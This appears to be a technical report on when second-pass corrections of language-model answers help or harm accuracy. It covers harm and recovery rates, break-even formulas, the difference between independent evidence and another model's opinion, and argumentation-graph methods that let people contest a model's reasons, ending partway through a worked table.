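# Guarded correction of language-model decisions by a second human or model signal, and what it cannot guarantee without evidence

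## What a guarded correction of a model's decision consists of

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Many systems now use one to make decisions, such as whether a claim is true or which diagnosis fits a patient. Guarded correction is meant to fix the model's wrong answers without changing the right ones. The system keeps the first answer unless a second judgment, from a person or a model, disagrees with it and the disagreement passes a test that the designers set beforehand.

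Suppose a system must decide whether a town's bridge opened in year A or year B. It answers A, but a second judgment is B. Five parts of the system determine what happens next.

The first answer is A, together with any confidence the system attaches to it. The stated reasons are whatever the system offers in support of A, for example, that a local history gives year A and that the road on the far bank was already open by then. Someone who knows that the road opened later can remove that reason, and in a suitable design the support for A then falls by an amount that anyone can calculate. Here, a decision is contestable when people can challenge and change its stated reasons with a predictable effect on the outcome.

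The second signal is a judgment, B, that may replace the model's decision, A. It must come from something other than the process that produced A: a person, another model, or a tool such as a search engine. The gate is the rule for deciding whether B replaces A, and the final answer is whichever of the two reaches the user. An override occurs when the gate lets B replace A.

A gate can act before or after a revision is produced. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reserves the word for a rule that uses only the first answer to decide whether to request a revision, which saves computation when none is requested. A rule that chooses between the two answers after the revision is produced doesn't save that computation, but it can use information from both answers. Here, "gate" refers to both kinds of rule.

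*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with all five parts. Several copies of a language model act as experts. Each proposes an answer, and then they argue for and against one another's proposals. The system builds a graph of which statements support or attack which, scores it with a fixed formula, and takes the best-scoring proposal as the first answer. The model that ran the discussion, called the orchestrator, then acts as a judge. It reads the proposals and a condensed transcript, and gives its own confidence in each proposal. If the judge prefers a different proposal, the gate blocks the change when the graph's confidence in the first answer exceeds the judge's confidence in the alternative.

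### Four outcomes and two rates

Anyone who knows the true answer can sort each decision to keep or change an answer into one of four outcomes. Suppose the system first answers that the bridge opened in year A. If that is right, keeping the answer leaves it right, and changing it to a wrong one is a harmful flip. If the bridge actually opened in year B, changing the answer to B is a helpful flip, and keeping A leaves it wrong.

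Zhang counted these outcomes for 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model reconsidered its own answers with no new information, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Two of the results are worth comparing. Llama-3.1-8B answered GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B answered BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages.

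| First answer | Revised answer | Outcome | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right answer kept | 186 | 2,762 |
| right | wrong | harmful flip | 44 | 159 |
| wrong | right | helpful flip | 381 | 122 |
| wrong | wrong | error kept | 708 | 227 |

Only flipped answers change accuracy. The smaller model gained 381 correct answers and lost 44, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. The larger model gained 122 and lost 159, which lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

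The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. For the smaller model, this was 44 out of 230, or 19.1%. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects. For the smaller model, this was 381 out of 1,089, or 35.0%. The larger model also had a recovery rate of 35.0%, and its harm rate was only 5.4%, but revision still lowered its overall accuracy.

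The explanation is the number of answers that each rate applies to. If *p* is the share of first answers that are right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × recovery rate − *p* × harm rate.

The smaller model started with *p* at 17.4%, so it had many wrong answers to repair and few correct ones to spoil, while the larger one started at 89.3%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity and the break-even point: revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). That multiplier rises with starting accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above one in nineteen, about 5.3%, means a net loss even if revision repairs every error.

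The two rates cannot be calculated from accuracy before and after revision alone. Reitich illustrates this with a result Huang and colleagues published in 2024, in which GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own work. The model may have changed eight correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed seventeen to wrong ones and corrected all nine that were wrong at the start, so the recovery rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Calculating the rates requires a record of each question's answer before and after revision.

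The rates also depend on which model advises and which one solves. In one of Reitich's own experiments, which used no gate, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again with another model's worked solutions in view. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

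Papers use different names for these outcomes. Reitich calls them corrections and corruptions, while Jin and colleagues call them positive and negative reversals. They also divide each count by the total number of questions, so ARGORA's percentages are not harm and recovery rates, and readers need to convert them before comparing them with Zhang's.

### Three meanings of "external"

Designers often call the second signal "external", but the word has at least three meanings in this setting, and they are easy to confuse.

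"External" can mean outside the scoring procedure. Jin and colleagues call their judge's verdict external because the judge is given neither the argument graph nor its scores. But the judge is the same model that, as orchestrator, gave every argument its initial score, and the main experiments used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, throughout. In the bridge example, the equivalent is to ask the same model again with the earlier scoring hidden. That can catch a mistake introduced by the scoring, for instance if the formula gave year A a higher score because it had more arguments than year B. But if the model learned the wrong year in training, hiding the scores won't correct it.

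A signal can also come from outside the model, either from a person or from a model with different training. Such a signal is more useful because another model may have learned the right year where the first did not. But both models and the person may have learned from the same mistaken web page.

The strongest meaning is that the signal depends on the fact. A newspaper from the week the bridge opened and the council's minutes both depend on it. A rough test is whether the signal would probably have been different if the bridge had opened in the other year. A model's memory loosely passes that test, because people who knew the date wrote some of the text it learned from. To count as evidence, a signal must therefore also bring information that arrived by some route other than the model's training.

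Evidence can still be wrong, as when a newspaper misprints a date. The type of source doesn't settle whether something counts as evidence. A resident supplies evidence if they attended the opening, but only an opinion if they are guessing. A web page found by a search engine adds no evidence if its author copied the year from a chatbot. ARGORA's "evidence support" grade doesn't show that an argument rests on evidence in this sense. The orchestrator assigns the grade by reading the argument, and that step doesn't check whether a cited newspaper exists.

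An experiment on speech transcripts shows how much the second and third meanings can differ. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compares language models that correct a draft transcript from its text alone with models that also receive the recording, which is evidence of what the speaker said. When the draft came from a different system, making the corrector an outsider, text-only correction still introduced errors into 18.1%, 4.0% and 13.8% of the error-free drafts in three collections of speech. With the recording, those figures were 2.6%, 3.0% and 6.9%. The gap was wider when models corrected their own drafts, at 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% without the recording and 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3% with it. In one case, the text-only model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which makes sense but is not what the speaker said.

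The two groups of correctors worked from different prompts, which may account for some of the difference in their results. The prompts probably don't explain why models did more damage to their own drafts when they had only the text, because the text-only prompt was the stricter one. With the recording, models correcting their own drafts left more correct words alone but repaired slightly fewer errors. On other systems' drafts, they also repaired more errors with the recording, though the different prompts may explain part of that gain.

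### From a legal right to language models

The demand that people be able to dispute automated decisions came from law and policy. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers purely automated decisions that organisations make about people. Where it allows such decisions based on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Australia's AI ethics framework lists contestability among its eight principles.

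Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that to meet such a demand, a machine must be able to explain itself in an exchange with the objector and then revise how it decides when an objection succeeds. Most AI systems were not built to do this. The paper proposed building this ability with computational argumentation, the formal study of arguments that support and attack one another. It is a position paper and reports no test of the idea.

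Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), from the same group at Imperial College London, applied the idea to language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. They point out that a user can always type an objection to a chatbot, but nothing guarantees that the objection will have the intended effect. In their design, the model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a verdict. For the claim that milk is good for a cough, one argument in favour is that it's a traditional remedy, and one against is that no scientific study confirms it. A user who thinks the second argument deserves more weight can raise its score, and the formula determines how far the verdict moves. Accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary prompting on three sets of claims, so the reason to prefer this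 method is that users can correct it. The design guarantees that a change to the arguments has a measurable effect, whether or not the objection behind the change is right.

In January 2026, ARGORA extended the approach from checking one claim to choosing among competing answers, and let a model raise the objections instead of a person. Work since then has mostly returned to human objectors. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, put argumentative language models on a website where people can contest mistakes in the reasoning and the system can draw on trusted outside sources. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) moves beyond true-or-false claims to open-ended decisions, and lets users change the general argument graphs from which the system builds its reasoning about each case. Vasileiou, Toni and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative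 Human-AI Decision-Making*, want the whole field to move towards systems that reason with people and whose decisions stay open to revision.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines decisions such as loan refusals that the applicant believes are mistaken. It finds that standard explanations of a model's behaviour can reveal errors near the applicant's case but give too little ground for overturning the decision itself. The applicant has a stronger ground if equally well-supported models disagree about the case, because the data on file may then not warrant the refusal. But to show that the refusal is wrong about whether they would repay, the applicant needs further information that overrules it. Similarly, disagreement between models over the bridge is a reason to doubt year A but doesn't establish the correct date.

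Jin and colleagues do not claim that ARGORA guarantees factual correctness without external evidence. They add that discussion among the experts does not guarantee it either when all of them share the same false belief. They recommend using ARGORA alongside document retrieval, tools or human verification.

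## Whether to let a model revise its answer when nothing new has been supplied

Asking a model to check its own answer is the easiest correction a designer can add, because it needs no search engine, second model or person. This is called intrinsic self-correction, or self-review for short. It also provides the least new information, because the second pass adds only the first answer to what the model already had.

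### The price of a second look

The break-even condition in the previous section sets how far the recovery rate must exceed the harm rate at a given initial accuracy. At 90%, the model puts nine right answers at risk for every wrong one it might repair, so recovery must exceed nine times harm. Solving the same condition for initial accuracy gives the highest starting point at which revision still breaks even:

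break-even accuracy = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate).

Zhang's counts show how much a model's starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B started so low on the GSM8K mathematics problems that it could break even with a recovery rate only about a fifth of its harm rate. On the BoolQ yes/no questions, Llama-3.1-70B needed a recovery rate 8.4 times its harm rate to break even, but reached only 6.4 times. Olmo-3.1-32B started at 85.8% on BoolQ and corrected 20.7% of its errors, a smaller share than either Llama model. It still gained 1.7 points because it spoiled only 1.4% of its right answers.

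In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), a correction procedure repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects. If both rates stayed fixed, the procedure would raise one model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%, with break-even at an initial accuracy of about 87%. In practice the rates shift when a better model replaces a worse one, so a break-even accuracy describes one model, task and prompt, and can't be used to predict how the next model will do.

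### Early gains that depended on the answer key

Several early papers reported large gains from self-review. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of those gains to the answer key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, the study in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers. The earlier procedures compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped revising once they matched. Correct answers were therefore never revised, so the harm rate was zero and accuracy could not fall. Even a model that guessed at random among the remaining options would gain.

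GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when an answer key determined which answers to keep. When the model had to decide for itself, one round of review lowered its accuracy to 38.1%.

That fall was extreme even for 2023, when GPT-4 lost only 2.5 points on a sample of the same questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look somewhat relevant, and that a request for review can lead a model to switch to one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. Llama-2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt told it to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the second wording lowered the score more than the first, so neither was better on both benchmarks.

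A weak first prompt can also make self-review look good. One earlier paper reported that scores rose from 44% to 67% after self-review on a task that requires a model to include given words in its text. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses. A majority vote over the same number of independent responses reached 88.2%.

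The 25.5-point gain by Llama-3.1-8B in Zhang's study is somewhat suspect on the same grounds. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports 86.2% accuracy for the same model on the same 1,319 problems before any extra training, compared with 17.4% on Zhang's first pass. The gap probably comes from how that first pass asked for the answers or read them. If the second pass was the model's first proper attempt at many problems, the gain is weak evidence that the model can find its own mistakes. If the model had started from 86.2% with the same two rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about 12 points. The rates would presumably have been different too, but the example shows that a large gain means little until someone has tried a better first prompt.

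### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-review requires a model to notice a mistake and then fix it. Tyen and colleagues tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. People with no special expertise marked the solutions for four of the five kinds and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

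Fixing mistakes went better. The researchers told PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, where the first mistake was. They cut each solution off just before that step, then had the model write a different step and continue to the end. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the type of puzzle. Some of those repairs came from simply trying again, because restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%. The figures for right answers that became wrong are rough, since most types of puzzle had only 45 right answers to begin with.

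However, in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), three models were given hints about where their errors were, and all three did worse as a result. The findings may conflict partly because cutting a solution off before the mistake removes the faulty reasoning, while a hint may leave it in view.

Li also found that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. An accuracy of 94% on 500 problems leaves about 30 errors, so the DeepSeek figure rests on roughly five repairs. If the pattern holds, better models need a higher ratio of recovery to harm but have a lower recovery rate with which to reach it.

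Models can also fail to use an ability they have. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models correct errors in their own text with how often they correct errors that come from outside. Most models corrected their own errors less often, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the shortfall was 41.4%. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" prompted some of the missing corrections, which suggests that the models could recognise the errors but did not check for them.

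Noticing that an answer failed may not be enough either. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to supply test questions without copying existing ones. Reflection raised every model's pass rate, but across 567 attempts after reflection, the models repeated their original kind of failure 85% of the time. In one case, o4-mini restated the rule against copying while choosing a question that broke it. Simply telling the models to try again worked about as well as some prompts that guided their reflection.

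### Tasks where the question supplies the check

If finding the error is the main difficulty, self-review should work best when the question itself makes errors easy to find. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including Mistral Large and Gemini Pro. The easiest task to check was satisfiability, which involves finding true or false values for variables so that every condition in a list of logical conditions is met. A proposed answer can be checked by going through the conditions one at a time, even though finding one that works can take a long search.

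On 234 of these puzzles, self-review removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the models. It spoiled at most 2.1% of all answers. A model that starts at 97% accuracy improves only if its recovery rate is more than 32 times its harm rate. Gemini Pro met that condition because it spoiled no correct answers, and it rose from 97% to 100%.

On other tasks, revision changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong. The highest figure was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Only 35% of Haiku's answers were right before revision, so its harm rate, the share of right answers that revision made wrong, was 38%.

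On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Haiku got 22 of 200 multiple-choice questions right. On review, it got 17 of those 22 wrong and 22 others right. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but it abandoned most of its right answers, so the review looks much more like a second guess than an ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

To see whether ease of checking explained the gains, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easy it is to verify answers to each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-review, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The amount of reasoning a task required also correlated with the gain, at 0.54. The film recommendation task scored low on both measures and lost 4.3 points after self-review.

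The relationship is loose, however. Logic-grid puzzles had the largest gain, 16.2 points, despite a below-average checkability score. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with checkability was only 0.13. Checkability is a sensible first guide to where self-review might work, but a designer still has to measure the result.

In the satisfiability experiment, the revision prompt told the models to verify each condition in turn, while the first prompt only required an answer that met them all. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt added no information about the task, but some of the gain may still come from its better instructions, as in the earlier studies. They also didn't compare self-review with a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

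A very high revision rate is a warning sign that can be detected without an answer key, because a model that changes nearly every answer probably isn't choosing which ones to change. In the word game Codenames, where many clues are acceptable, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell.

### Gates that see only the first answer

Zhang's study covers more models than that of Stav and colleagues, and its results are less favourable. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. In a separate test on BoolQ, 11 models revised the same first answers under five different instructions, all of which lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to switch added more changes from right to wrong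 than from wrong to right.

Revision corrected some answers and made others wrong, so Zhang trained classifiers to act as gates, predicting in advance which answers would benefit. The classifiers used features of the first answer, such as the probability the model assigned to its words, its length and whether it followed the required format. Unlike later gates in this report, they had no access to the revised answer or to any second signal. Predicting which answers will benefit is harder than spotting doubtful ones, because a doubtful answer can be wrong and stay wrong after revision.

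The gate made revision worthwhile for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Accuracy was 80.8% at first, 72.3% when the model revised everything, and 86.0% with the gate, which let through 276 helpful flips and 106 harmful ones. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%.

A gate therefore improves on the first answers if it lets through more helpful flips than harmful ones, but it improves on revising everything only if it blocks more harmful flips than helpful ones. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reached 43.6% with the gate, 26 points above its first answers, but revising everything reached 43.0%, so the gate itself added only 0.6 points.

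Zhang also recorded whether a selector chose to keep the first answer, always revise, or use the gate for each model and task. The chosen policy was less accurate than the model's first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

Zhang reports having complete, matched records of first and revised answers for only two of the GSM8K runs. For the rest, the gate results come from summaries, and the surviving records don't confirm that each gate was built and scored on different questions. Any overlap would make the gates look better than they are. In three cases, the gate let every revision through according to the summary, yet its accuracy differs from that of revising everything, which is impossible if both figures describe the same questions.

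In one of the two runs in the matched records, 650 of 1,319 first solutions hit the length limit before the model had finished reasoning, so some flips may reflect interrupted work. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. They show that a gate of this kind can help or can lose a large gain, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does either.

### Training a model to revise

All of these results depend on prompting a model that may never have learned to revise, but training can teach it to. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition mathematics had fallen from 52.6% to 41.4% when it reviewed its work. After training, it scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% after review.

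Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Before training, revision changed 15.8% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.6% from wrong to right. After training, it changed 1.4% from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right.

When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on examples of successful corrections, it mostly learned to make small changes or none. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, had a similar result. A model can earn full reward either by improving its answer on the second attempt or by getting the first attempt right and changing nothing. They solved this by adding a bonus for turning a wrong answer right and a heavy penalty for turning a right answer wrong. The training required an answer key, which the model no longer needed once it was trained.

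Many models now do something like self-review before they give an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such reasoning models did on mathematics problems after reaching their first candidate answer. More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The rechecking took up between 17% and 48% of the text the models generated and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

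Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions with different amounts of rechecking. More rechecking improved results by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Explicitly asking a model for another review will probably find fewer errors if the model has already checked its work.

Newer training methods have brought modest gains on small models. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, the fuller of two methods raised average accuracy on four sets of problems by 1.0 to 5.4 points across seven open models. For the model that improved most, 4.8 of the 5.4 points came from a first stage that trained it to prefer correct steps and did not teach self-correction. Training also requires some existing reasoning ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement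 learning did not produce self-correction in Korean when the models reasoned poorly in that language.

The most impressive results are in mathematical proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model asked to write and grade a proof at the same time tended to declare it correct, even when a separately trained checker easily found flaws. They began rewarding the model for grading itself accurately as well as for the proof. Repeated self-review then raised its proof scores, though their own checker assigned those scores. Human experts judged the competition results, in which one model wrote, checked and revised its proofs and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

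Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, entered a similar system in the 2026 Olympiad. Three versions of the Nemotron model wrote and revised proofs with no tools or internet access. The search accepted a proof only when two of the versions each judged it eight times and gave it full marks every time. Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required.

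The system's own estimate was about 32. The extra points came from two flawed proofs, which the official graders gave one point each. A separate jury of models later overrated the same two proofs. Trained checking had helped the system considerably without outside information, but further checking by models did not expose the remaining errors.

### When to allow it

The table applies the break-even formula to some of these results. The harm and recovery rates for the studies by Stav and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues were converted from figures published as shares of all answers.

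| Model and task | Source | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | Stav and colleagues | 34.6% | 49.7% | 6.1% | 89% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | Stav and colleagues | 11.0% | 12.4% | 77.3% | 14% | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
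| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | Zhang | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics, before training | Kumar and colleagues | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics, after training | Kumar and colleagues | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% | +4.4 |

Haiku and Olmo gained similar amounts of accuracy, but only Olmo mostly left right answers alone when revising. If Haiku kept revising at the same rates but started with accuracy above 14%, it would lose accuracy.

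A reasonable rule is to let self-review change answers only when the system's initial accuracy, measured on a sample of its own questions with known answers, is clearly below break-even. Revision should also still improve accuracy after the first prompt has been improved, and it should beat a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute. Tasks whose answers the model can check against the question are the most likely to pass these tests. If revising every answer passes them comfortably, a gate may not be worth building.

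The formula gives equal weight to spoiling a correct answer and repairing an incorrect one, which is often wrong. In a medical system, changing a correct diagnosis could do far more damage than a repair does good. Zhang gives a version that multiplies the harm by a chosen weight, though the experiments use a weight of one. With a weight of three and an initial accuracy of 90%, the recovery rate would have to exceed 27 times the harm rate for revision to be worthwhile.

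When self-review fails the test, the first answer should stand unless a second signal gives grounds to change it. Self-review may still be useful for choosing which answers to send for a second opinion. BoolQ allows only yes or no, so any changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Leaving aside unreadable outputs, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 281 questions. Its first answer was wrong on 122 of them, or 43%, compared with 10.7% of first answers overall. Accepting all the revisions caused a net loss of 37 right answers. Sending those 281 questions, 8.6% of the total, to a person or a search tool would have given a chance to correct about a third of the model's errors.

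The question about the bridge's opening year belongs in that group. Its wording gives a model no way to check whether year A or year B is correct, so if the model switches years after reconsidering, the system should look up the date before changing the answer.

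## Setting out the reasons so that a correction can reach the decision

Suppose someone researching the bridge finds that the road on the far bank, which the system gave as a reason for year A, opened two years later than that. The easiest way to report this is to type it into the chat, but the model may accept the point about the road and still answer A.

Freedman and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in how language models produce text, which can lead to different replies to the same objection. Without that randomness, the model would reply the same way each time, but the person objecting still couldn't predict how much the road would affect the answer. The written reasons may also have little to do with the answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* cites earlier findings that a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning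 it writes out before answering, leaves out factors that affected the answer. If the claim about the road didn't lead the model to A, disproving it may not change the answer.

An argument graph, or quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), is a set of arguments joined by support and attack links, with a fixed formula that turns them into scores. The model writes the arguments, but the formula determines the answer, so anyone can change an argument and recalculate the result.

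### From reasons to a score

Freedman and colleagues first ask the model for one argument that supports a claim and one that attacks it, and let it decline if it has no convincing argument. They can then do the same for each of those two arguments, giving up to seven statements including the claim. Next, the model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the argument is true and makes a good case for or against the statement it is linked to. The formula then calculates each argument's strength by adjusting its score for its own supporters and attackers. A claim with a strength above 0.5 counts as true. If there are several candidate answers, each can have its own graph of arguments, and the system picks the answer with the highest strength.

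The formula is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, and it dates from 2016. It starts with the arguments that have no supporters or attackers, whose strength is simply their base score, and works up towards the answer. At each argument, it combines the strengths *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ of all the supporters into one number:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × (1 − *v*₂) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ).

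It does the same for the attackers, and the combined strength of an empty group is 0. If *b* is the argument's base score, *s* the combined strength of its supporters and *a* that of its attackers, then

- if *s* = *a*, strength = *b*;
- if *s* > *a*, strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *a*);
- if *a* > *s*, strength = *b* − *b* × (*a* − *s*).

Net support moves the score from *b* part of the way towards 1, and net attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

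For the bridge, suppose the model produces one argument on each side of each answer.

| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Base score of the answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Supporter | 0.8: the road on the far bank was already open | 0.5: a guidebook gives year B |
| Attacker | 0.3: a list of that year's public works omits the bridge | 0.4: the builder had closed by then |
| Strength of the answer | 0.80 | 0.64 |

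The strength of A is 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.80, and that of B is 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.64, so the system answers A.

The person who knows about the road can now correct the graph. If they cut the link between the road and A, only the attacker is left, and A drops to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. If they keep the argument but lower its base score to 0.1, A drops to 0.6 − 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.48. B wins in both cases. They can also work out that A and B tie when the road's score is 0.4, so any lower score makes B win.

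The objector can also correct the decision by adding an argument. Suppose they attack the road argument with a new one, that the notice of the road's opening is dated two years later, and give the new argument a base score of 0.9. The road argument's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and A's falls to about 0.47. Adding an argument may be the better habit, since the next person to look at the graph sees both the original reason and what was wrong with it.

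Freedman and colleagues give an example of the second kind of correction. A system built on the Mixtral model had wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 was enough to change the label to true.

### What the formula guarantees

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of DF-QuAD. To state these properties, they classify each argument below an answer as "pro" or "con" by counting the attack links on the path from the argument up to the answer. The argument is pro if the number is even, including zero, and con if it is odd. The notice about the road is con for year A because it attacks something that supports A. An argument that attacked the list of public works would be pro because it would attack an attacker.

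Under the first property, base score contestability, raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the answer's strength, and raising a con argument's base score never raises it. The second, argument relation contestability, applies the same rule to adding a new argument with one link. Lowering a score or removing an argument works in reverse.

The proof follows the change up the path. A stronger supporter can't weaken what it supports, and a stronger attacker can't strengthen what it attacks, so the change keeps its direction at each support link and reverses at each attack link. An even number of reversals restores the original direction. The second property follows from the first, because adding an argument has the same effect as raising its base score from zero.

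The proof requires the graph to be a tree with the answer at its root, so that every argument has exactly one path to the answer. Otherwise, the date of the road might support A directly and also support an argument against A. Raising the date's score would then raise A's score along one path and lower it along the other. The net effect would depend on the other numbers, so people could still calculate it, but they couldn't tell from the links alone whether A's score would rise or fall.

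The properties guarantee only that more support never lowers a score, not that it raises it. If year A had a second supporter with a strength of 1, the combined support would be 1 whatever the road's score was, and A would stay at 0.88 even if someone removed the road. Freedman and colleagues show that another formula, the quadratic energy model, avoids this. It adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers', so every change moves the answer at least slightly, except when scores are stuck at the ends of the scale. In their tests it was slightly less accurate than DF-QuAD.

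When A and B each have their own graph, the guarantee covers the strength of each answer separately. If the mistake about the road is also in B's graph, correcting A's graph doesn't remove it from B's, so the objector has to find and correct it again.

The formula gives the same result whether or not the objector is right. Someone who misremembers the road's opening date can also lower the score to 0.1, and A drops to the same 0.48. If the bridge did open in year A, that is a harmful flip.

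### Finding the reason that decides the result

A graph with four arguments is easy to read, but one built from a discussion among several models may not be. In ARGORA, Jin and colleagues build a separate tree for each expert model's proposed answer. The experts then add supporting and attacking arguments, up to three levels. ARGORA doesn't add up the scores of experts who agree, so one expert with a well-supported case for year B can beat two who favour year A.

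Discussions among models are often repetitive, which is a particular problem for DF-QuAD. Suppose the graph for year A contained the road argument three times in different words, each with a base score of 0.8. The combined support would be 0.992, and A would have a strength of 0.877. Removing one copy would lower A's strength only to 0.864, and the objector might conclude that the road hardly mattered.

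ARGORA tries to prevent this by measuring how similar the arguments are in meaning. It drops a new argument that is too close to one on the level above, then drops any that are too close to others under the same parent. If the first step would reject every candidate, it keeps the least similar one. The filtering removes paraphrases, but it would probably keep two arguments that differ in wording but rely on the same mistaken source.

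To find out which reasons matter, ARGORA removes one link at a time and recalculates. Removing a link cuts off an argument together with everything beneath it, and leaves all the base scores as they were. The argument's impact is

impact = strength of the answer − strength of the answer without the link.

An argument with a positive impact helped the answer, and one with a negative impact hurt it. ARGORA reports the argument with the largest impact in either direction, the argument with the largest impact among those linked directly to the answer, and the chain leading up from whichever lowest-level argument has the largest impact.

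The bridge has four links to try.

| Link removed | Impact on its own answer | Strength of A | Strength of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.80 | 0.64 | A |
| A's supporter (the road) | +0.38 | 0.42 | 0.64 | B |
| A's attacker (the list of works) | −0.12 | 0.92 | 0.64 | A |
| B's supporter (the guidebook) | +0.28 | 0.80 | 0.36 | A |
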